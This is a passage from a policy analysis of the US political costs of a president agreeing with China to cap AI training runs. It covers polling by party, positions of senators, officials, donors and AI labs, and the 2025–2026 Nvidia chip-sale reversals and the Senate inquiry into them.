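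To defend a training cap, the president might ask voters whether America and China should both stop before building something neither can control. Opponents would rather ask whether Chinese officials should decide how powerful American AI may become. Both questions are loaded, and many people could honestly answer yes to the first and no to the second. Even neutral pollsters have to choose what to mention. In 2023, YouGov tried three wordings of a question about pausing AI development because its original version told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders supported a pause.

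### Where the parties differ

Republicans and Democrats agree more about the pace of AI development than about the AI race. In the table, Pew's figures for each party include people who lean toward it, and Politico's compare 2024 Harris and Trump voters. All the polls are from 2026.

| View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 64% | 76% | 54% |
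| AI is moving too fast (YouGov, May) | 71% | 77% | 68% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June) | 52% | 56% | 49% |
| Development should pause (Politico, September) | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew, June) | 43% | 34% | 54% |

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they feel about AI than in which way they lean. In late September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

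A Democratic president who accepted a cap would therefore have the support of most of the party's voters, at least at first. A Republican would face a party in which a small majority thinks AI is moving too fast and an equally small majority thinks winning is very important. Many Republicans must hold both views. They could support or oppose the cap, and Republican politicians and commentators would have a lot of influence over their choice.

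Neither party has much public trust to lose on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, though that figure partly reflects opinions of Trump himself. Voters might be open to a new policy, but a president would have little trust to draw on to persuade them that it was necessary.

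### How many votes the issue moves

A president loses votes over an issue only if people care enough for it to change their vote. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026, just 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, points out that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. Only about 2 percent both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue.

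Saying these voters "don't care" is a little unfair. They could choose only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may worry about that first. Others may have seen no candidate who offered to do anything about AI. Still, a president who relied on these voters in a hard fight over a training cap could find that most of them vote on other issues.

The best reply is that the poll was taken too early. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher quit and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore recounts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. Data centers also became a prominent issue in major midterm races, although the votes against them in November were mostly about local burdens. These events may have made AI a higher priority for many people.

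There is some evidence that concern about AI was rising even before September. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, though it had been 40 percent in 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, but has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

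Pew and Gallup took their 2026 surveys before the September warnings, so they would have missed any rise in worry that followed. Quinnipiac polled before and after the warnings. In March, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 percent did. The number of worried people may therefore have changed less than the headlines suggest. People who were already worried may have become more so, or more willing to vote on the issue, without changing their answer.

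Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), the successor to its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, found large increases in how many Americans use AI and say they know about it. As a result, more Americans may notice if a president changes AI policy.

A rough example shows what these numbers could mean in an election. Suppose that 6 percent of voters care enough about AI to consider switching sides over a training cap, that two-thirds of them favor the cap, and that a quarter of each group switches. The president would gain 1 percent of the electorate and lose half a percent. If the share who care had tripled since June, the net gain would be 1.5 percent. But if two-thirds of those who cared opposed the cap, perhaps because they had money or jobs in the industry, the president would have a net loss of 1.5 percent, even if most of the country favored the cap.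 In 2020, Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one point each.

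## Who in Washington and the industry would resist or support a reversal

Few Americans base their vote on AI, so a president who wanted a training cap would probably worry more about the people who work on it than about voters. Senators can hold up nominees and spending bills, donors can pay for a primary challenger, and a former adviser can go on television and accuse the president of surrendering to Beijing. Some of these people would support the cap. Neither party has settled its position. When Bessent proposed AI talks with China in May 2026, Semafor found that supporters and skeptics did not divide cleanly by party.

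### Republicans who want to beat China

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, told a Senate hearing in June 2026 that no contest matters more for America's future than beating China in AI. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) also quotes Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, as saying the country could not afford to let an adversary gain a technological edge. An equal ceiling on both countries would remove the prospect of a larger American edge without giving China one, and Banks would almost certainly call that losing.

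Republican hawks can already advance bills with Democratic help. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to Roll Call. If a president signed an agreement on a cap, the hawks could refuse to fund inspectors or insist that the agreement go to the Senate as a treaty, which 34 senators can defeat.

They do take some of the dangers seriously. In a letter published by his office, Senator Banks commended five senior officials for managing the "novel security threats" from advanced AI, including those raised by Anthropic's Mythos, so he could probably accept shared testing standards if Chinese officials learned nothing useful from them.

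So far the hawks have been fairly gentle with Trump. On November 20, hours after he returned from meeting Xi in Shenzhen, two House Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security Committee) and John Moolenaar (Select Committee on China), asked him to do more to compete. They warned that Beijing is using AI to make foreign companies depend on Chinese technology, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. The chairmen wanted the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computers and to tell agencies to use their products.

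Trump could do all of that and still accept a cap on the largest training runs, since most cheap models would fall below it. He would have more trouble with the chairmen's reasoning, because they treat every Chinese gain in AI as an American loss.

### The letter from 17 Democratic senators

Two months earlier, 17 Democratic senators had sent Trump very different advice. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led their letter of September 23, the day before Trump's talks with Xi in Washington. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes passages in which the senators ask for guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using AI, human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification" that both governments are keeping their word. The quoted passages do not mention slowing down.

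Seventeen Democratic senators wanted Trump to seek a mutual slowdown with China, or even a temporary pause, according to a Politico story relayed by the Greek outlet ENIKOS in *17 Δημοκρατικοί γερουσιαστές πιέζουν τον Τραμπ για συμφωνία-ορόσημο με τον Σι* (2026). IANS's more detailed *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they asked him to consider a mutual pause as part of an effort to prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons.

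Most likely, the senators mainly requested guardrails and asked Trump to consider a pause, which would make these accounts compatible. But IANS paraphrases the request for a pause, so it's hard to tell how firmly the senators put it. The request doesn't show that all 17 would vote for a training cap. The committee's Democratic staff left the pause out of their summary, perhaps because guardrails are easier to defend.

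The letter would still help a president who changed course. The senators compared the task to arms control with the Soviet Union, and having asked Trump to negotiate, they would find it harder to attack him for doing so. They still used the language of the race, writing of protecting American "leadership in AI", and they and the two House chairmen would agree that American AI should be strong. But the senators regard Xi as a necessary partner in limiting AI, while the chairmen regard him as a rival to outsell.

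Other Democrats asked for less. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 colleagues wrote to Rubio and Bessent on September 18, asking for shared standards and red lines, a crisis channel, and talks between American and Chinese researchers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) contains no call for a pause. A week later, Trump agreed with Xi to a dialogue and an incident channel, which met much of the request. Bernie Sanders asked for much more. He wanted the two presidents to negotiate a halt, and thought the slowdown laboratory leaders had proposed was not enough, according to the Indian newspaper Jagran (2026).

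### Democrats who also want to win

Senator Chris Coons of Delaware would be one of the harder Democrats to persuade. In November 2025 he and Republican Tom Cotton introduced a resolution in favor of American "advantage and dominance" in AI, and he said the country's prosperity and safety depended on winning the race (Senator Coons's office, 2025). Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he led another resolution with Pete Ricketts, which had the support of 16 senators from both parties (Senator Coons's office, 2026). NOTUS's *Bipartisan Senators Push Tough China Stance Before Trump-Xi Summit* quotes his fear that Trump would concede too much "in exchange for fig leaves".

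Many Democrats support both restraint on AI and rivalry with China. Elizabeth Warren signed Van Hollen's letter and also wants Congress to pass a law keeping advanced chips from China. Five Democratic senators complained in August that the administration's handling of new models was unpredictable, but the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* quotes them as strongly supporting America's "competitive lead". *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that in early December Elissa Slotkin of Michigan proposed an immediate pause on the most advanced models, on new data centers, and on sales of powerful chips to China.

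Many Democrats would probably support a cap in principle and then ask what China got in return. If the agreement gave China access to Blackwell chips, Warren, Coons and Slotkin might all withdraw their support.

### Conservatives who distrust AI companies

Some Republicans dislike AI companies more than they dislike regulation. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release. A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, joined liberal organizations such as Public Citizen in a letter, published by Americans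 for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that asked the Senate for mandatory safety standards.

These conservatives beat the industry in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a bar on state AI rules from a budget bill. When the industry tried again through the NDAA, Senator Markey's office (2025) pointed out that Trump had since endorsed an idea that nearly every Republican senator voted down in July.

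Some critics of Silicon Valley are also hostile to China, however. Hawley introduced another bill in January 2025 that would cut most AI ties between the United States and China, including joint research. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a public statement that October supporting a ban on superintelligence, but he has also called for confrontation with the Chinese Communist Party for years. A president who gained such people's support by restraining OpenAI could lose it by admitting Chinese inspectors.

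### The officials who built the policy

Officials who wrote the race policy could do unusual damage to a president who reversed it, because reporters would treat them as experts on what the president was giving up. While in office, they can also delay the change, leak or resign. David Sacks reportedly helped delay Trump's voluntary testing order in May 2026 with a phone call. Marco Rubio, who called winning the AI race "non-negotiable", would have to explain that statement if he stayed in the cabinet during negotiations.

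Some officials who have defended the American lead could support an incident channel or a testing agreement without contradicting themselves. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued in 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He was still in office when Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy for Sullivan, later joined Anthropic. Bessent has defended both the dialogue with China and the American lead. To support a low training cap, officials like these would need to argue that the danger had changed.

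### Technology donors

The largest political committee opposed to strict AI rules is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main political committee. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026, according to reports that February.

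That same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The two largest efforts on the other side had announced more than nine times as much. Committees raise and spend most of their money late in a campaign, so the final totals for 2026 were presumably higher. Public First Action also favors export controls on chips, so a president could not count on it to defend an agreement that loosened them.

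$125 million spread over 50 House races is $2.5 million each, close to what a typical winner spends on an entire campaign. Donors could punish a president's allies for supporting a training cap by paying for advertisements about other issues, such as immigration or prices. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that shares a strategist with Leading the Future, spent about $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, mostly on advertisements about subjects other than cryptocurrency.

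This money has limited influence. It did not save the ban on state AI rules, and candidates who wanted to restrict data centers still won in November 2026. Donors are most effective on questions that voters don't follow, such as the wording of a reporting rule. Money would matter less for a ceiling signed with Xi, which would be front-page news.

### The laboratories

Leaders of AI laboratories would give a president the most useful support for a reversal, and also the most awkward. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown. Amodei and Altman also wanted the United States to coordinate the pace of AI development with China. Altman suggested that Trump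 and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement (Forlini, 2026, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

Trump answered on Truth Social that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that a president with a high IQ was the only guardrail the country needed. He singled out Amodei and referred to the administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering", and Forlini reports that people in China saw the proposal as a way for the United States to keep its lead.

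Leading AI companies that supported a reversal could help a president in ways no senator can. They could show Congress the evidence that worries them, open their training records to inspectors before any law required it, and tell their shareholders that a common limit would save money. Opponents would reply that leading companies always like rules that stop others from catching up. That suspicion is fair, but it would be stronger if the companies asked for a limit on newcomers rather than on themselves.

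Their support is also less solid than the September statements suggest. Amodei asked companies to slow down together, which an executive can favor without accepting a cap set by two governments. OpenAI's president had helped fund Leading the Future, and OpenAI's trade group lobbied against the chip-tracking bill that month. Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's campaign against the chip bills, according to Roll Call. Nvidia would have good reason to oppose a cap, which would make the hardware it sells less valuable. Huang also has a personal relationship with Trump.

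### How their criticism reaches voters

The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues in *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that American presidents decide on war and peace mainly with other elites in mind, rather than the public. She concentrates on legislators, military leaders and senior civilian officials. They can withhold votes or cooperation, and they can testify or leak to alert voters to a decision they would otherwise have ignored. Presidents therefore bargain for their support or silence by offering them funding for a favored program or a say in the policy.

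Saunders finds that this bargaining tends to favor hawks. A president with a dovish reputation needs hawks to vouch for a decision and has to offer them something in return, while a hawkish president needs less protection. She studied wars, whereas an agreement on computing power would involve fewer generals and more chief executives. Still, the hawks' demands are easy to guess. Banks might keep his criticism mild if the president signed every chip bill and spent more on military AI. Beijing would then have less to gain from the agreement, so each concession to hawks at home could weaken the president's position in the negotiations.

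Once elites speak out, many voters follow the leaders of their own party. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that when leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely move with them, and when the leaders disagree, those people split by party. Adam Berinsky (2007) found that voters can also react against the other party's leader. Many Democrats opposed the Iraq war although prominent Democrats had said little against it, and he thinks they did so because George W. Bush supported it.

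The first week after an announcement would be important, because most people have no opinion about a training cap and would hear about one from politicians they already like or dislike. If Trump announced it, many Republicans would hear that the deal was tough and historic, and some Democrats might distrust it because it was his. If a Democrat announced the same deal, Republican voters would probably hear that it was a surrender.

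Elites do not fully control public opinion on foreign policy. In survey experiments, Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff (2017) found that people's own values and the views of other ordinary Americans also shape it, even when elites are silent. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so a senator who attacked a cap would be disagreeing with many of his own voters and would do better to attack China's side of the bargain.

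### The new Congress

Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, and will take over the committees in January. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote on November 19 to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to become majority leader. He estimated that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, nine more than in the outgoing Senate, after victories in states such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for a select committee on AI, and for senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction.

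In the contest, Democrats had a choice between a leader known for pressing Trump to restrict chips and one who had just asked him to negotiate with Xi, though senators would also have weighed many other things. Warren and Maria Cantwell, who both signed Van Hollen's letter, are the senior Democrats on the Banking and Commerce committees and are in line to lead them. As chairs, they would be the people most likely to call hearings on an AI agreement, which both have already asked for.

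With 56 Senate seats, Democrats could hold hearings and issue subpoenas on their own. They would need 4 Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and 11 to approve a treaty, override a veto or convict a president after impeachment.

Hearings would be more dangerous for a president who traded chips for a cap than for one who simply accepted it. Warren, rather than Republican hawks, could choose the subject, and she would want to know which companies had influenced the terms. The hawks could still question witnesses.

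Congress can also refuse to fund parts of a reversal. Since 2011 it has used spending bills to bar NASA from cooperating directly with China without special clearance. A similar clause could stop the Commerce Department from testing models with Chinese officials. Republicans will no longer be able to add one on their own, but they will have more than the 41 Senate votes needed to hold up a spending bill until the clause is included.

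Impeachment is the least plausible response. A majority of the House can impeach, but the Senate has never removed a president. In 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump over the attack on the Capitol, ten short of the number required. Democrats might want to impeach him again for other reasons, but it would be strange to charge him over a lawful agreement that many of them had requested. Delivering chips that Congress had banned would be a more serious charge.

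### Trump and his successors

Opposition to the same agreement would differ depending on who signed it. The table gives a rough judgment of that opposition for an agreement with a low training cap and inspections.

| | Trump | Republican successor | Democratic successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican hawks | Uneasy; many would criticize the details | Open revolt by some, including rivals for the nomination | Nearly united against it |
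| Most Democrats | For the cap, against any chips given in return | Much the same | For it, with hawks such as Coons in doubt |
| Populist conservatives | Mostly loyal to him | Divided | For limits on companies, against the deal |
| Technology donors | Little hold on him, more on his allies | Strongest hold | Money for the president's opponents |
| Laboratories that favor pacing | Supportive but wary of him | Supportive | Supportive |

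Trump cannot run again, so donors and primary voters have less power over him than over any successor who wants a second term. He would also have to retract the word "hoax", but his supporters have forgiven bigger reversals. If Rubio or Vice President JD Vance ran in 2028 and had to choose between defending the agreement and promising to leave it, the reversal might hurt him more than it hurt Trump.

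A Republican successor would be in the weakest position to reverse the policy, because they would lead Trump's party without his hold on it. They would need donors for the next campaign, and ambitious Republican senators could campaign against the cap. Democrats might supply the votes to approve an agreement, but relying mainly on them would invite a primary challenge.

A Democratic president would start with more allies in Congress than a Republican would but, if Saunders is right, would have to concede more to win over a few hawkish members. The senators elected in 2026 will serve until January 2033, throughout the next president's first term, although the 2028 and 2030 elections could change the majority. A Democrat who wanted a treaty would probably need at least ten Republicans to vote for it. Hawley might be easier to persuade than Banks, but he would want to know why the treaty required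 Chinese inspections in Missouri.

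## What the chip-sale reversals of 2025 and 2026 cost

No president has signed a training cap, so any estimate of the political harm from signing one must start from similar decisions. The closest recent one is Trump's choice to let Nvidia sell China AI chips that American officials had blocked. That weakened the race policy without fully reversing it, and many Republicans objected. The decision did him very little political harm for more than a year, but by early December 2026 a Republican-led Senate committee had authorized a subpoena for his Commerce secretary.

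| When | Decision on chips for China | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Officials require a license for the H20, with no end date | Leaders of the House China committee had asked for limits |
| July 2025 | Officials promise Nvidia H20 licenses | The committee's Republican chairman protests; no vote |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China | Letters and statements; no vote |
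| December 2025 | Trump allows the H200 in return for a 25% share | Negotiators had just dropped the GAIN AI Act |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department writes the H200 rule | A House committee backs the AI OVERWATCH Act, 42 to 2 |
| May 2026 | Officials grant H200 licenses | Three chip bills enter the Senate's defense package by July |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Hearings, then the subpoena vote |

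### The H20 in 2025

Trump first tightened the controls. In January 2025, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat asked the White House to consider restricting Nvidia's H20 chip. In April, officials told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

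The administration reversed itself within about three months. On July 14 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. Lutnick said China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology. He also tied the decision to a trade deal over rare earth magnets, which China had been withholding. Moolenaar objected in a letter on July 18. Five days later the White House published the AI Action Plan, which was hard to reconcile with the decision.

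Neither chamber of Congress voted on the H20. Gallup put Trump's approval at 37 percent in July and 40 percent in August. Few Americans had heard of the chip, and many other things affect approval ratings, so these figures show only that his approval did not fall sharply.

The revenue-sharing arrangement in August was easier for critics to attack than the sale itself. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and settled for 15. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for license applications. Moolenaar worried that earning money from licenses would give the government a reason to grant more of them. Congress still did nothing, and Beijing did far more to limit the sales by discouraging Chinese companies from buying. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter that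 ended in April.

### How the GAIN AI Act left the defense bill

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or another adversary. Jim Banks led the proposal and Elizabeth Warren supported it. The Senate included it in the defense bill it passed in October 2025, but the House had already passed its version of the bill without it.

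That left the act to be decided in private negotiations, as the ZTE amendment was in 2018. Nvidia and the White House, including David Sacks, lobbied against it. Microsoft supported it, since it buys huge numbers of chips and would gain from being first in line. In the first week of December, Huang met Trump and Republican senators and told reporters that the act would hurt the country more than Biden's diffusion rule. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that leaders would look for another bill to attach it to.

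The negotiators released a defense bill without the act on December 7, and Trump announced the H200 decision the next day. The bill received 77 votes in the Senate both in October, when it included the act, and in its final form, which did not. Trump got his way without a veto, and no Republican had to choose between him and the hawks in a recorded vote.

The hawks continued to oppose the chip sales. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict such sales by law, with only two members voting no. Sacks opposed the bill, and several pro-Trump commentators attacked it online. Members risk fairly little by objecting in a committee vote, because a bill still has to pass the full House, but this vote showed how few Republicans on the committee were willing to defend the policy. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, later said that he had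 warned about licenses for Nvidia and AMD a year before the scandal, according to ChinaTechNews (2026).

### Licenses with few buyers

The government planned to collect its 25 percent share through a tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China, instead of openly taxing exports. Officials granted H200 licenses in May 2026, the month Trump visited Beijing, but Chinese companies ordered very few of the chips.

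The low political cost of the reversals is less informative than it seems, because the policy changed little and so gave opponents little to criticize. No Chinese laboratory had trained a leading model on several hundred thousand licensed H200s, so senators never had to explain such an outcome to voters.

Supporters of Senator Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act were still gaining ground on July 15, when he got the bill into the Senate's defense package (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

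Democrats used Xi's visit to Washington in September to repeat this criticism. Roll Call reported that on September 23 Schumer accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Schumer was faulting Trump for not racing hard enough, but on the same day 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to negotiate guardrails with Xi.

### The Nvidia inquiry

In November 2026 the argument shifted from what the government had allowed to whether it was enforcing its own rules. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Justice and Commerce departments were investigating whether buyers of Nvidia's chips had illegally sent them on to China. One company under scrutiny was Megaspeed, a buyer based in Singapore. Huang resigned on November 12 after admitting to an affair with a business executive whom American authorities suspected of links to Chinese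 intelligence. Because she had worked at Megaspeed, the affair also raised questions about export controls.

Some of the blame soon fell on the Commerce Department. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cited sources who said that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had stalled. Bessent told CNBC that his department and others had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that raise national security concerns, but that the Commerce Department "has the pen". Cabinet members rarely single each other out like this on television. If the sources are right, Trump was being blamed for a delay he had tried to end.

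On November 16 the department restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls this the first policy response to the scandal. In the previous sixteen months, letters from Republican hawks had produced nothing comparable.

By then, Nvidia's shares had fallen so far that they helped wipe out the Nasdaq's gains for the year (Tangermann, 2026, *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*). Administration officials spent a weekend planning Huang's return, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026), and Trump made himself part of the controversy by calling in to a board meeting to argue for it. The directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Nvidia announced the decision on November 23, and its shares rose by more than 30 percent that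 day. The company said in a statement that "senior levels of the United States government" had given it input, and that it was therefore confident there was no national security risk (Mollman, 2026, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*).

When a reporter asked whether the falling share price had influenced him, Trump answered "Probably so", but said that the long term mattered more (Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*). He was willing to vouch for an executive during an open inquiry partly because one company's shares had fallen. A president who wanted a training cap could face more pressure, because a cap could hurt the shares of many companies at once.

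### Republicans turn on the Commerce Department

Some lawmakers called the reinstatement "reckless", according to CBS News' *Trump and tech leaders cheer Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (2026). The next day Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, predicted that Warren and several Republicans on the Banking Committee would "put the screws to these people". Tom Cotton wrote that he had warned the administration "from the start" about smuggling and remote access. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) raised the possibility of a veto-proof majority for tighter controls, but nobody had yet counted votes on a final bill.

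Lutnick made things worse for himself by backing out of testimony he had agreed to give on December 10. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, said he would vote to subpoena him. Lutnick promised to appear on December 17 only after negotiations with Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, and help from the White House.

The committee questioned Huang in public on December 3. Scott said in his opening statement that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said that Nvidia's general counsel had testified the day before to having direct access to shape export rules before the department issued them, and to sharing drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance.

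At the same hearing, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, moved to let Scott subpoena Lutnick if Lutnick failed to appear again. The committee agreed by voice vote with no audible objection (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Scott endorsed the three chip bills the same day.

The allegations could damage Trump politically even though senators had not proved that Lutnick or his department did anything illegal. Kennedy said there was an "appearance" that officials were failing to enforce the controls, but he offered no specific evidence that they had knowingly let chips through, according to *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (Hanson, 2026). *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes Nvidia as a witness in the criminal smuggling cases rather than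 their focus.

### What the polls measured

YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (2026) found that in mid-November, 54 percent of Americans thought the affair had compromised national security and 17 percent thought it had not. After Huang's reinstatement, YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026) found that 19 percent approved of Trump's involvement and 60 percent disapproved. More than 19 percent of Americans call themselves Republicans, so many members of Trump's party must have withheld approval. Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal* described a more mixed reaction among voters in early December.

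None of these results shows what voters think of selling the H200. A voter could dislike a president's interference in a company's choice of chief executive and have no opinion about chips. *New Poll* (2026), a press release carried by Common Dreams, comes closer. It reports that voters wanted to pause Nvidia's sales to China, but the survey came out on the day of the reinstatement, when the news about the company was very bad. Pollsters paid much less attention to chip sales in 2025, so there is no good earlier figure to compare it with.

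The contrast still fits the research on audience costs, which holds that voters can punish a broken promise only if they notice it. For over a year, the story was mostly about license policies and chip names. It reached a much larger audience when it involved a famous executive, a suspected spy and a falling stock market.

### The administration's defense

The White House rejects the claim that Trump has been weak on export controls. Answering Schumer in September, its spokesman Kush Desai said that Democrats had "stood idly by" while Biden let critical technology go abroad, and that Trump had introduced "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

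The first half of that answer is somewhat persuasive. Biden's rules let Nvidia sell the H20 in China, and the company earned about $17 billion there in its financial year ending January 2025, though not all of it from AI chips. It earned very little from Trump's H200 licenses. The second half of the answer is harder to defend, because Biden's officials did not let China buy the H200, and Trump's officials had also withdrawn the diffusion rule.

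Officials also make a strategic argument for the sales. If Chinese companies build their systems on American chips, they will depend on American suppliers, and Huawei will have fewer customers. Nvidia can spend the revenue on research, and keeping Blackwell chips out of China would preserve the American lead in the meantime. This is a reasonable case for selling less advanced chips, but it works only if Chinese companies buy many of them. The administration therefore can't easily claim both that the sales keep China dependent and that they are too small to matter.

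As evidence of enforcement, the administration can point to the November rule and to the seven Asian companies that, according to Nash, the Commerce Department has restricted. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's return* that Trump says Huang "did nothing wrong" and that Nvidia's board asked Trump for an assurance about national security before it acted. Trump told CNBC that he gave one based on everything the government knew. Investigators were still working at the time, so the assurance could have been premature even if it turns out to be right.

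### Scandal, election or policy

The midterm elections and Huang's resignation came nine days apart, and either could have changed how Republicans behaved without changing what senators thought of chip sales. The sequence of events therefore fits the idea that loyalty protects a president from the political consequences of a reversal only at first, but does not prove it.

Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said in a CBS interview recorded on December 3 that the election defeat had made Republicans ask whether they had been too much of a rubber stamp for Trump. Bacon, McCaul and Tillis were already retiring from Congress and could speak more freely because they would not face another primary. But Scott, Kennedy and Cotton had also joined the criticism, and they were staying.

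The election can't fully explain why Republicans opposed Trump over the Nvidia affair. Lotz and Pantazi describe it as one of the few issues on which they had broadly defied him, but the election alone should have led them to rebel on many. The scandal must have mattered in its own right, perhaps because it let Republicans oppose Trump while sounding tougher on China than he was.

Neither the scandal nor the defeat explains the chip bills, which were in the Senate package by July. Discontent with the policy had been growing since at least the committee vote in January. Most plausibly, hawks built support slowly, and the two events then made it much less risky for other Republicans to join them. It is impossible to tell from one case how much each factor contributed.

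### How far the lesson carries over to a training cap

Democrats who attacked the chip sales could support a training cap without contradicting themselves, because a license to sell chips gives China hardware it can use, while a cap limits both countries. Warren drew that distinction at the hearing when she said the country needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", then argued that no American wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

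Republican hawks would be harder to satisfy. Scott condemned the flow of chips and said in the same statement that "Sitting this race out is not an option." That objection applies more directly to a cap than to H200 sales, because Trump could say that selling chips abroad was a way of racing.

Nvidia, which spent 2025 helping Trump keep chip limits out of the defense bill, would probably oppose a cap, so a president could not count on the same quiet first year. The political damage might also come sooner. The chip sales brought in visible revenue at once, while their danger was uncertain and distant. A cap would frighten investors on the day it was signed, and its main benefit, preventing a disaster, would be hard for voters to see.

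The trouble over enforcement is the part of the episode most likely to recur. Republicans tolerated a decision to sell China weaker chips, but became much less patient once they suspected that the Commerce Department was failing to stop the smuggling of better ones. Margaret Brennan, the CBS interviewer, pointed out that any new law would still depend on the president to enforce it, and McCaul agreed. A cap on training would also depend on the president. If reports emerged that China was training models above the limit and that American officials had known for months, senators who had accepted the agreement would want to know who had delayed, and could issue subpoenas without opposing mutual restraint itself.

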